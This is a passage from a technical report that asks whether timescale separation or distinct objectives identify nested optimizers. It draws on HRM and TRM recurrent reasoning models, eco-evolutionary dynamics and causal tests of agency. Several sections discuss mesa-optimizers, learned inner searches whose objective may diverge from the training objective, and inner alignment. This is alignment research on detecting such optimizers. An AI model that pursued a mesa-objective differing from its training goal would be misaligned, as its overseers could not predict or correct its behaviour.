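A settled loop would forget its starting point $w_0$, but a truncated one doesn't. With $r = 0.9$, moving the starting point by 1 moves the result by 0.59 after five steps and by 0.005 after fifty. MAML, the method whose outer loop chooses the inner loop's starting weights, relies on this. If the inner loop always ran to the same minimum, the choice of starting weights would make no difference and the outer loop would have nothing to improve. (In a real network the start can also determine which of several minima the inner loop reaches.)

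Truncation also distorts the inner objective. If $w$ starts at zero and the outer optimizer chooses $\theta$ so that $w$ reaches $c$ after exactly five steps, it must choose $\theta = 2.44\,c$. The outer loss is then zero, but the inner objective's minimum lies far from $c$. With the same $\theta$, $w$ reaches $1.59\,c$ after ten steps and $2.43\,c$ after fifty. More inner optimization therefore makes the result worse, even though $\theta$ was optimal for five steps.

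There is a second kind of truncation, in which the inner loop may run for a long time but the outer optimizer looks back at only its last steps. Suppose the inner state settles at a fixed point $z^* = F(z^*, \theta)$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $F$ with respect to $z$. If $I - J$ is invertible, the settled state responds to the weights according to

$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta},$$

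and when the inner process contracts, $(I - J)^{-1} = I + J + J^2 + \dots$. The one-step gradient keeps only the first term, which saves memory because the program needn't store the earlier steps. It is accurate when $J$ is close to zero, so that the inner process settles almost at once. In a direction where $J$ is 0.9, the full sum is 10 and the one-step gradient captures a tenth of it. If $J$ is zero in another direction, the one-step gradient gets that direction right, so the update ends up pointing the wrong way as well as being too small.

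### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a useful test because its designers claimed that its fast part settles before its slow part moves. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 27 million parameters with two recurrent modules, each with its own hidden state. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow state stays fixed. The slow module then updates once, using the fast module's latest state, and the cycle repeats. The network produces its answer from the slow state. Trained on only 1,000 puzzles, each in many shuffled versions, it solved 55% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus.

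Wang and colleagues describe a process they call hierarchical convergence. In each cycle the fast module reaches a local equilibrium, the slow update shifts that equilibrium, and the fast module begins to converge again. This is the procedure of singular perturbation. Their evidence is a plot of how much each state changes per step. The changes in the fast state shrink within a cycle and jump after each slow update, while those in the slow state shrink steadily.

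The plot comes from a model trained on about 3.8 million puzzles rather than the one trained on 1,000. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) adds in *Less is More* that it shows seven fast steps per cycle, whereas the experiments used two. To come within 1% of an equilibrium, the fast state would have to cover about 48% of the remaining distance at each of seven steps, or 90% at each of two. Jolicoeur-Martineau observes that even in the plot, the slow state's changes stay clearly above zero at every step, and the fast state's changes get close to zero only after many cycles.

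Convergence matters to HRM because Wang and colleagues train it with the one-step gradient, which they justify by assuming a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau designed the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) to do without that assumption. It still has a fast state and a slow one, but a single small network updates both, and the gradient passes through a whole cycle of six fast steps and one slow step. Changing one feature at a time gave these scores on Sudoku-Extreme:

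| Model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with the one-step gradient | 56.5% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with one state | 71.9% |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |

Going back to the one-step gradient removes almost all of TRM's advantage over HRM. We would expect this if training treats the inner process as settled when it is far from settled, though accuracy is only indirect evidence about convergence. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried replacing the recursion with a solver that iterates to a fixed point, which slowed training and made the model generalize worse.

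However, a network can be trained to settle. In *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026) added training terms that push the hidden state towards a stable equilibrium, and reported 93.7% on Sudoku-Extreme with a model of about TRM's size. They also changed other parts of the training, so convergence may not fully explain the result. But the result counts against any general claim that settling harms this kind of model.

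### Stable on hard puzzles, unstable on easy ones

HRM's behaviour with frozen weights also raises doubts about convergence. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked its hidden state on single puzzles. On the hard test puzzles, further computation left HRM's output unchanged once it had found the solution. But on puzzles with only one row or even one cell missing, it stayed at the correct solution only about 75% of the time. In some of the remaining cases, it found the answer early and then changed it to a wrong one, much as the truncated toy optimizer runs past $c$ when given more steps.

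Ren and Liu attribute the failures on simple puzzles to the training. Each segment of computation learns to solve a very hard puzzle in a single pass, so the model gets little practice at leaving a nearly solved puzzle unchanged. Adding partly solved copies of the training puzzles removed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%. The two modules stayed the same, so whether the inner process had a stable equilibrium depended on the data the outer optimizer used.

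Ren and Liu also found false fixed points, where the hidden state converges to a wrong solution and stays there, sometimes permanently. When there are several fixed points, the weights and the puzzle don't uniquely determine "the settled value of the fast part", even if the state settles.

### Whether HRM needs two modules

Whether HRM needs a fast and a slow module is a separate question from whether the fast one converges. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure. The Transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without tuning, and HRM's extra computation may explain part of the difference. Most of the gain came from an outer loop that feeds the model's result back to it for another round. Going from one round to two added 13 points,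 and going from one to eight doubled the score.

Another critique, *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), reports that an enlarged fast module alone performs about as well as the fast and slow modules together. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compares shared and separate modules at equal size, with more mixed results. One shared module was better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules were slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life.

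Papers on language models disagree in a similar way. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports that an HRM-style design outperforms other recurrent designs. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) objects that earlier comparisons of this kind also varied parameter count or computation. In its own matched test, which added only a second state and the two-speed schedule, scores rose by more than a point on three benchmarks, fell by more than a point on three others, and dropped substantially on a set of mathematics problems.

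A trained model can depend heavily on its slow part even if a differently trained model would not need it. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) reports that holding the slow state of a trained language model at its initial value raises the deepest version's prediction error by 4.0 nats (units of log-probability), nearly doubling it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that HRM's two states have separable roles, though a recurrent Transformer without the hierarchy does slightly better at Sudoku.

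According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, the slow state holds the current proposed solution and the fast state holds the intermediate work that leads to the next one. This explanation doesn't depend on the states' speeds, and it would account for why TRM did worse with one state or seven than with two.

Either way, HRM's modules are parts of one network and learn from the same error signal. Wang and colleagues interpret the model's intermediate Sudoku answers as something like a search with backtracking, while Ren and Liu think the process is closer to guessing. Neither study shows that each module searches for states that score well on its own objective. HRM therefore tests whether a fast process settles inside a slower one, but it may contain only one inner optimizer or none.

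### Many speeds without a gap

A later model, from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026), replaces the two speeds with a continuous range. Its network has one state with 512 channels, each of which keeps a running average of the network's outputs. The fastest channel holds only the latest output, while the slowest replaces 1/49 of its content at each call of the network. The rates in between are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each is less than 1% below the one before and the range has no gap.

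On Sudoku-Extreme this model solved 91.2% of the test puzzles at the end of training, compared with 77.3% for TRM in the same experiment. TRM had deteriorated late in training, so the gap was smaller at each model's best checkpoint, where this model scored 92.1% and TRM 88.3%. Giving every channel the same intermediate rate reduced the final score to 81.9%. A spread of speeds therefore helped, but the speeds didn't have to fall into two groups. These figures are all averages of two runs.

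Glass and colleagues do divide the rates at one point, by taking the network's answer only from the slower half of the channels. Taking it from all channels lowered performance by about four points on average, but one of the two runs was almost unaffected. The boundary is a designer's choice about which channels should produce the answer, and nothing in the list of rates marks it.

The training procedure, which follows HRM's, also puts these models in the third regime. The weights change after every segment of 21 calls, while the state carries over to the next segment of the same puzzle. If we ignore the network's feedback into its own state, the slowest channels keep about 65% of a disturbance from one weight update to the next. By the formula above, they lag the weights by a little under two updates. This lag is small compared with a run of about 65,000 updates, so the weights can still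 change far more slowly than the state, even though the state persists across individual updates.

At test time the weights are frozen, but the inner process often hasn't finished after its usual 16 segments. Running the same weights for 64 segments solved more puzzles, raising the score from 91.2% to 96.7%. Continuing solved more puzzles than it ruined, unlike in the toy optimizer or in HRM on easy puzzles, where running longer made results worse.

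### Evolution as fast as ecology

Evolution is the usual natural example of a slow outer process. According to *How does genetic architecture affect eco-evolutionary dynamics?*, biologists traditionally assumed that evolution was much slower than ecological change, but recent studies have found many cases where evolution over a few generations alters the surrounding ecology.

The best-known experiments use microscopic animals called rotifers and the algae they eat. In 2003 Takehito Yoshida and colleagues showed that the algae could evolve as fast as the two populations rose and fell. *Cryptic Population Dynamics* describes the mechanism in later work on the same system. The proportions of different algal genotypes change in parallel with the total number of algae, which lengthens the predator–prey cycles and puts the two populations out of phase.

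Sometimes the changes in the genotypes almost exactly cancel, so the total amount of algae stays nearly constant while the number of rotifers goes up and down. Someone who recorded only the totals might conclude that the rotifers don't depend on the algae. Unlike the floor averages in Simon's building, the total is a poor summary, because the composition of the algae changes as quickly as anything else.

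The effect can show up within days. *Change in prey genotype frequency rescues predator from extinction* reports an experiment in which rotifer numbers fell and then recovered if the algae could evolve. The proportions of two algal types shifted during the first half of an eight-day period, and the rotifer population grew faster after the less defended type became more common. That link was clear at only one of the salt concentrations tested.

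In 2010, Michael Cortez and Stephen Ellner reversed the usual order by analysing predator–prey models in which evolution is fast and population sizes change slowly. The mathematics works equally well in either direction. These models aren't nested optimizers in the full sense, because changes in population size aren't an optimizer, but they show that selection can be faster than what it acts on.

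In *How fast is fast?*, DeLong, Forbes and colleagues (2016) compared measured rates of change across many species. On average, traits changed about a quarter as fast as population size, and generally no more than two-thirds as fast. These are observed speeds, not relaxation rates, but if relaxation rates also differ by a factor of about four, the gap is far smaller than the factor of 22 that the earlier 10% rule requires.

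The ratio can also change within one population. In the model from *Natural Selection as a Process That Increases Metabolic Entropy Production?*, the speed of evolution relative to ecology is proportional to the variance in how fast individuals take up food. A population with little variation evolves slowly and has a slow manifold in the usual sense. If mutation restores the variation, evolution speeds up, and the population can lose the timescale separation that made two levels a good description.

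## Whether rates or objectives divide optimizers

If a population loses the timescale separation between its evolution and its animals' behavior, some variants still leave more offspring than others, and the animals still look for food. But anyone who divides systems by rate would have to conclude that the two levels have become one. Researchers who work on mesa-optimization would divide the system by what each process optimizes, so a change of speed would not move the boundary.

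### What marks an inner optimizer

According to Hubinger and colleagues, whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behavior. Evan Hubinger described this definition as "very mechanistic" on the interview podcast AXRP (2021). He mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as one of the alternatives, in which one treats a system as pursuing a goal whenever this helps to explain what it does.

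On the mechanistic definition, an inner optimizer searches for outputs that score well on its own objective, and it exists because the outer optimizer selected it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected human brains for reproductive success. People who decide not to have children are acting on objectives in their brains that differ from reproductive success. Similarly, once training has ended, a network's outputs no longer depend on the base objective. If the network is a mesa-optimizer, they depend on its mesa-objective.

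The strongest argument for dividing optimizers by objective is that we sometimes need to know an optimizer's objective to predict its behavior. For example, the maze agent that learned to reach red doors might be searching for doors or for red things, and we need to know which to predict what it will do among blue doors and red furniture. Measuring how quickly its hidden state relaxes wouldn't help, because the two possible agents could have identical rates.

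One can also define nesting without mentioning time. The thesis *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) treats it as a game in which each player is a subset of the parameters with its own loss. In a nested game, one player's problem contains the solution of the other's:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta F(\theta, w^*(\theta)), \qquad w^*(\theta) = \arg\min_w f(w, \theta).$$

The toy nested optimizer has inner objective $f = \tfrac{1}{2}(w - \theta)^2$ and outer objective $F = \tfrac{1}{2}(w - c)^2$. The inner solution is $w^* = \theta$, so the outer solution is $\theta^* = c$, and neither calculation involves a rate.

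A small change to the toy shows that nesting affects the answer and not just the notation. Charge the outer optimizer for large values of $\theta$, so that $F = \tfrac{1}{2}(w - c)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$. If the outer optimizer allows for the fact that $w$ will follow $\theta$, the best choice is $\theta = c/2$. If it treats $w$ as given, the first term is a constant and the best choice is $\theta = 0$. The corresponding updates are

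$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\varepsilon\,[(w - c) + \theta] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\varepsilon\,\theta.$$

With the right-hand update, $\theta$ ends at zero even when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which gives the two parameters a hundredfold rate gap. The left-hand update still takes $\theta$ to $c/2$ when $\varepsilon = 1$ and there is no gap. So whether an optimizer is the outer part of a nested problem depends on whether its update includes the inner parameter's response, not on how slow it is.

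In a footnote, Behrouz and colleagues say they use "two-level" to describe an optimization procedure, whereas in classical multi-level optimization the problems themselves form a hierarchy. Momentum is two-level only in their sense. Its inner objective has no minimum, so the optimization problem for the weights can't contain an inner solution.

Linear attention is closer to a nested problem than their description suggests. They write that no gradient passes through the memory $M$ when gradient descent trains the three projection matrices. But the key and value matrices affect the layer's output only through $M$, so without such a gradient they would never learn anything. In ordinary training the gradient does pass through $M$, which means that the outer update includes the inner response. (They may only mean that the outer optimizer doesn't adjust $M$ itself.)

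### One optimizer with two speeds

Now apply the fourth test, which asks whether a proposed split falls where one optimizer ends and another begins. Consider gradient descent on

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100x^2 + y^2).$$

The parameters share one objective and one update rule, and neither affects the other. They relax at rates 100 and 1 only because the objective curves more steeply along $x$ than along $y$. By time 0.05, $x$ has covered 99% of the distance to its minimum and $y$ only 5%. Dividing optimizers by relaxation rate would therefore cleanly separate these parameters into two levels, with a gap as wide as the one in the toy nested optimizer at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

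Real training can produce a similar false positive. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, studied gradient descent on whole training sets, without the noise of sampling batches. They define the sharpness $S$ as the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most steeply. With learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies the displacement $x$ in that direction by about $1 - \eta S$. When $S$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$, so $x$ changes sign at every step and grows.

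In one of their runs, they trained a Vision Transformer on images with $\eta = 0.01$, so the threshold was 200. The sharpness reached it after about 2,900 steps. At a sharpness of 202, the factor would be $-1.02$, and the oscillation would double in size every 35 steps. The loss started to rise, but then the sharpness fell back below 200 and the oscillation shrank, so the training didn't diverge. After that, the sharpness stayed close to the threshold, and the loss went down over the long run.

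The explanation comes from expanding the gradient around the smoothed path $\bar{w}$. If $u$ is the direction of the oscillation, then

$$\nabla L(\bar{w} + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar{w}) + xS u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S .$$

Over many steps $x$ averages to zero, so the middle term disappears. But $x^2$ doesn't average to zero, and the last term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Cohen and colleagues therefore replaced the oscillation by its average effect:

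$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right].$$

They call this equation a central flow. The variance $\sigma^2$ of the oscillation takes the value that holds the sharpness at $2/\eta$. Their derivation is informal and assumes that the oscillation is fast compared with the rest of training. In the experiments, though, the central flow stayed close to the true weights, while the usual smooth approximation to gradient descent drifted away.

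Several groups had already reported between 2018 and 2021 that sharpness settles near $2/\eta$ while the weights oscillate without diverging. The central flow added a law that describes how the averaged weights slowly change, without including the individual oscillations. In this report's terms, the averaged weights form a level.

One algorithm produces both the oscillation and the drift by descending one loss, so there is no second optimizer. The oscillation in effect performs gradient descent on the sharpness, but the program doesn't store the sharpness or search for weights that reduce it. The sharpness therefore doesn't count as a second objective under the definition from Hubinger and colleagues.

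This false positive is more of a problem for averaging than for relaxation rates. At the threshold the factor is about $-1$, so the oscillation is fast but hardly decays. It would therefore turn up in a search for fast motion with a steady average effect, but not in a strict search for fast-relaxing variables.

### Two optimizers at one speed

The opposite error occurs in the toy nested optimizer when $\varepsilon = 1$. The eigenvalues are then $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$, so both parameters spiral in together and the system has no rate gap, although its two objectives are unchanged. Without the gap, the optimizer is harder to analyse but converges much faster. Starting from $\theta = 1$ and $w = 0$ with $c = 0$, both parameters are within 0.01 of $c$ by time 10, compared with about time 460 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

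Networks that modify both their own weights and the rule for changing them, as part of Hope does, are a harder case. In the most thorough form of this design, the parameters that determine how the network learns are among those it changes, and they all change at the same time. Such a network needn't have a slow set of weights or a gap between rates.

If a self-modifying network has one objective for storing what it reads and another for improving how it stores, a rule based on rates would miss one of the two optimizers. A rule based on objectives is also hard to apply when both objectives use the same variables, because neither can easily be matched to variables of its own. Some self-modifying networks may have no boundary between inner and outer optimizers under any criterion.

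A defender of rates could object that the test is unfair because it counts optimizers by their objectives and then faults rates for giving a different count. The objection is partly right, since "nested optimizers" means that one process sets the conditions under which another works, and that doesn't strictly require two objectives. However, the maze agent and the toy with the cost on $\theta$ give independent reasons to care about objectives. In the maze, the objective determines where the agent goes, and in the toy, nesting determines where $\theta$ ends up, neither of which can be predicted from the rates.

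### The same motion under two descriptions

A more serious difficulty affects both sides. The derivation below is original to this report.

Take the toy nested optimizer at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, with $c = 0$ for brevity, and define two new variables:

$$u = w - 1.0102\,\theta, \qquad v = \theta - 0.0101\,w .$$

Here $u$ measures how far the system is from its slow manifold, and $v$ is nearly the same as $\theta$. Substituting the toy's equations gives

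$$\frac{du}{dt} = -0.990\,u, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -0.0101\,v .$$

This is plain gradient descent on the single objective

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.990\,u^2 + 0.0101\,v^2\right).$$

There is no inner target here, and $u$ and $v$ do not affect each other. Every run of the nested optimizer is also a run of this one in different variables, and the only approximation is the rounding of the coefficients.

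The translation works in the other direction too. Start with gradient descent on $\tfrac{1}{2}(100x^2 + y^2)$, the false positive from earlier, and define

$$w = x + y, \qquad \theta = \frac{x + 100y}{101}.$$

The equations then become

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -101\,(w - \theta), \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{100}{101}\,w .$$

Now $w$ appears to track a target set by $\theta$, while $\theta$ moves to bring $w$ to zero. These are the equations of the toy nested optimizer with an inner rate of 101 and an outer coefficient of 0.99.

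So a criterion that gives the same answer in all variables can't count two optimizers in one of these systems and one in the other. Relaxation rates can't pass the fourth test for this reason, since smooth changes of variables preserve them. A criterion that distinguishes the two systems has to treat some variables as the right ones. Rates appeal to realists because they don't depend on the choice of variables, but this also prevents them from identifying nested optimizers.

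Does the difficulty go away when the rate gap does? Above $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the toy's eigenvalues are complex, while gradient descent near an ordinary minimum always has real ones. No smooth change of variables can therefore turn the spiralling system into plain gradient descent. But if we differentiate the equation for $\theta$ and eliminate $w$, we get

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \frac{d\theta}{dt} + \varepsilon(\theta - c) = 0$$

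for every value of $\varepsilon$. This equation describes a ball that rolls with friction in the bowl $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon(\theta - c)^2$, and it is the standard continuous form of gradient descent with momentum. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* covers damped oscillators of this kind, and shows how to write them in terms of the gradient of a single function, their energy. A spiral rules out plain gradient descent, then, but it doesn't show that there are two optimizers. Behrouz and colleagues would count the momentum as a level, but most people who train a network with momentum would say that they are using one optimizer.

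### Grounds for privileging variables

An obvious reply is that $w$ and $\theta$ are real parts of the system and $u$ and $v$ are not. In a computer, $w$ and $\theta$ would occupy separate places in memory, and separate lines of code would update them. A programmer could freeze $\theta$ by deleting the line that updates it. Freezing $v$ is possible but awkward, because $\theta$ would then have to shift by 0.0101 for every unit $w$ moves.

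This seems a good reason to prefer $w$ and $\theta$, and it is objective, because where a number is stored in memory is as much a fact about a system as its relaxation rates are. It also works for the most common case, since a network's weights and activations are stored separately and change in different ways.

Dividing optimizers by physical storage works less well inside the activations, where a mesa-optimizer has no region of memory to itself. In von Oswald's networks, researchers had to know what they were looking for before they could find the matrix $\Phi$. If a network ran two optimizers in the same activations, this criterion wouldn't separate them.

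Causal experiments offer another way to justify a choice of variables. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In one of their examples, a mouse chooses between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, but the floor is icy, so the mouse ends up in the square it chose only 75% of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left and lets the mouse learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, even if it fits perfectly, because it wouldn't adjust if the pipe got wider.

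Their algorithm turns such experiments into a diagram. It changes how one variable depends on others and checks which decision rules shift in response. To separate goals from means, it also cuts a variable off from everything downstream of it. If the mouse still responds to changes in that variable, it wants the variable for its own sake. The algorithm thus finds the decisions and the objectives they serve without anyone specifying them beforehand.

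Someone still has to choose the variables. Kenton and colleagues advise picking ones that we know how to measure and change, and that can vary independently of each other. But they accept that what counts as a decision or an objective depends on which variables the model includes. For instance, if the model leaves out the true objective, the algorithm labels the immediate causes of that objective as objectives.

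The experiments also involve time. A change to a mechanism has to last many episodes so that the mouse can adapt to it, and the experimenter records the result only after learning has converged. A change to an ordinary variable affects a single episode, too late for the mouse to adapt. In practice, this method of finding objectives requires waiting for slow processes and isolating fast events, but it doesn't require a gap between the rates of the inner and outer optimizers. At $\varepsilon = 1$, one could still change the toy system and wait for both parameters to settle.

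### The direction of influence

The direction of influence doesn't seem able to replace the choice of privileged variables. An outer optimizer sets conditions for an inner one, but the inner one can also influence the outer. In the toy nested optimizer, $\theta$ sets the target for $w$, and the position of $w$ drives $\theta$. One-way influence isn't enough to identify an outer optimizer either, since the temperature of the tea determines what the thermometer reads and the tea isn't an outer optimizer.

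The test from Kenton and colleagues is more discriminating, because it checks whether the outer process would respond to a change in the inner one. Suppose someone alters the inner objective so that $w$ settles at $2\theta$ instead of $\theta$. The toy's outer optimizer then brings $\theta$ to $c/2$, so $w$ still ends at $c$, whether $\varepsilon$ is 1 or 0.01. In the version of the toy whose outer equation is $d\theta/dt = -\varepsilon(\theta - c)$, $\theta$ still goes to $c$ after the same alteration, so $w$ ends at $2c$. Both versions brought $w$ to $c$ before the alteration, but only the first did so by responding to $w$.

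Changing $c$ doesn't change the rule by which the inner parameter follows $\theta$. That rule depends only on the inner objective, whereas the outer parameter's settled value depends on both objectives. This asymmetry determines which optimizer is the inner one, regardless of their speeds.

It does depend on the variables, though. Holding $v$ at any value doesn't change where $u$ settles, and vice versa. An experimenter who could control only $u$ and $v$ would find two separate processes with no nesting.

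The result also depends on which changes the experimenter tries. If a change reverses the inner response, so that $w$ settles at $-\theta$, the toy's outer optimizer pushes $\theta$ the wrong way and $\theta$ diverges. Kenton and colleagues describe a thermostat with the same weakness. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent on its own. It becomes one if we include the designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. An outer optimizer that first measured how $w$ responds to $\theta$ would pass both tests.

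For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement-learning training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces. A network that learns in context may be an exception, since it can adapt within an episode. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by contrast, ignores a system's origin and considers only whether the finished machine's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs and actions in a decision problem. The drawback is that the interpretation needn't match anything outside the machine. Even a machine without outputs can have one, with "actions" that exist only in the interpretation.

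### How conventional objectives are

So far the objectives have seemed fixed, and only the variables have been in question. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that attributing agency to a system requires prior choices about where its boundary lies, which causal variables to use, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes count as adaptation. They consider each of these choices arbitrary.

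A system's behaviour doesn't determine its goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour therefore add a principle, such as a preference for simple rewards.

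Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioral objective" for the objective one would infer from perfect observation of what a system does, and they concede that even bricks arguably have one. A bottle cap's behavioral objective is to act like a bottle cap. The mesa-objective is supposed to exclude such cases because it is the standard that the network's own search uses.

Inspecting an optimizer's internals doesn't always determine its objective. Behrouz and colleagues interpret linear attention's additions to its memory $M$ as gradient descent on $-\langle Mk, v\rangle$. If the memory starts at zero, the total after several tokens is also one step of gradient descent on the squared prediction error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - Mk\rVert^2$, summed over those tokens. Von Oswald's interpretation uses this second objective. The same additions could therefore be many steps on an objective with no minimum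 or one step on an objective that has one.

An intervention can sometimes distinguish the two objectives. With a one-dimensional memory, $k = 1$, $v = 2$ and a step size of 0.1, both objectives move the memory from 0 to 0.2. If the memory starts at 1, the first moves it to 1.2 and the second to 1.1. An algorithm that takes several steps and corrects its errors will behave like the second, not the first. The ambiguity is greatest for very simple inner processes, which are the ones we understand best.

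Smooth dynamics leave more room for choice. The direction of steepest descent depends on the metric, the rule for measuring distance between states. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) considers which systems count as gradient descent when both the cost and the metric can be chosen freely. Away from equilibrium, any smooth function that steadily decreases along the motion can serve as the cost. For example, $dx/dt = -x$ is gradient descent on $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ with the ordinary metric, and on $x^4$ with the metric $4x^2$. The second description fails only at $x = 0$, where its metric vanishes.

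*On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (2014) finds that a fixed objective generally has several suitable metrics. The false positive from earlier can similarly be described in more than one way. Its motion is gradient descent on $\tfrac{1}{2}(100x^2 + y^2)$ with the same learning rate for both variables, or on $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + y^2)$ with a learning rate a hundred times larger for $x$ than for $y$. The rate gap comes from the objective in the first description and from the learning rates in the second.

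*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if Abel and colleagues are right, agency is a property of perspective and not of the system. It instead proposes three ordered classes of information processing and reserves agency for systems that reach the highest. The objection describes an unwelcome consequence but doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to future work.

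They also move too quickly from "depends on a choice" to "arbitrary". Here too, a division can be relative to our choices without being conventional. Once we fix the boundary, the variables and the range of changes to try, experiments can show whether a system adapts and what it adapts towards. The choice is conventional where several options are equally good. One such case may be whether a network's random-number generator belongs to the agent, an example Abel and colleagues take from earlier work.

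The number of optimizers can also be relative in this way. Kenton and colleagues analyse a reinforcement-learning system in which a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. A fully detailed description contains two agents, because the critic aims for accurate predictions and the actor aims for high ones. A description that leaves out the variables connecting them contains a single agent, which aims for reward. Both descriptions are accurate, but it would be a mistake to treat only the critic as an agent, since that implies the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

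### Objectives for the parts, rates for their separation

The two criteria answer different questions, so one can use them together. First find the optimizers from their objectives, using the variables that storage and experiments support. Then use the relaxation rates, or an averaging argument, to decide when each optimizer can be studied with the others held constant or summarized. The counts needn't agree:

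| System | Optimizers by objective | Levels by relaxation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer in cooling tea | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient descent on $\tfrac{1}{2}(100x^2 + y^2)$ | 1 | 2 |
| Toy nested optimizer, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 2 | 2 |
| Toy nested optimizer, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 2 | 1 |
| Three nested optimizers, $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$, $\varepsilon_2 = 0.5$ | 3 | 2 |

The third row is the case most people have in mind when they talk about levels of optimization. The fourth row has two optimizers, but nobody can analyse either alone, so someone worried about the inner objective would have to study the whole system at once.

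Behrouz and colleagues come close to this arrangement because they give each problem its own objective and use update frequency only to rank the problems. A combined criterion would also test by experiment whether one problem depends on another, and measure their rates to see whether the slower one changes slowly enough to be treated as constant.

Combining the criteria doesn't remove their weaknesses. Counting optimizers still requires privileged variables, and dividing them into levels still requires a cut-off if the rates are evenly spread. Better experiments can at least improve the choice of variables.

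We also cannot use objectives to separate optimizers that have the same objective. Kenton and colleagues discuss a game in which a robot helps a human and both have the same utility. Their algorithm merges the two into a single agent, which they regard as an error and hope to fix. Nested optimizers could raise the same problem. If inner alignment succeeded completely, the mesa-objective would match the base objective, and we would count only one optimizer if we used objectives alone. We would then have to identify the inner optimizer by its own search and by the fact that training selected it. A wide rate gap could help, because researchers could freeze the weights and watch the inner search run by itself.
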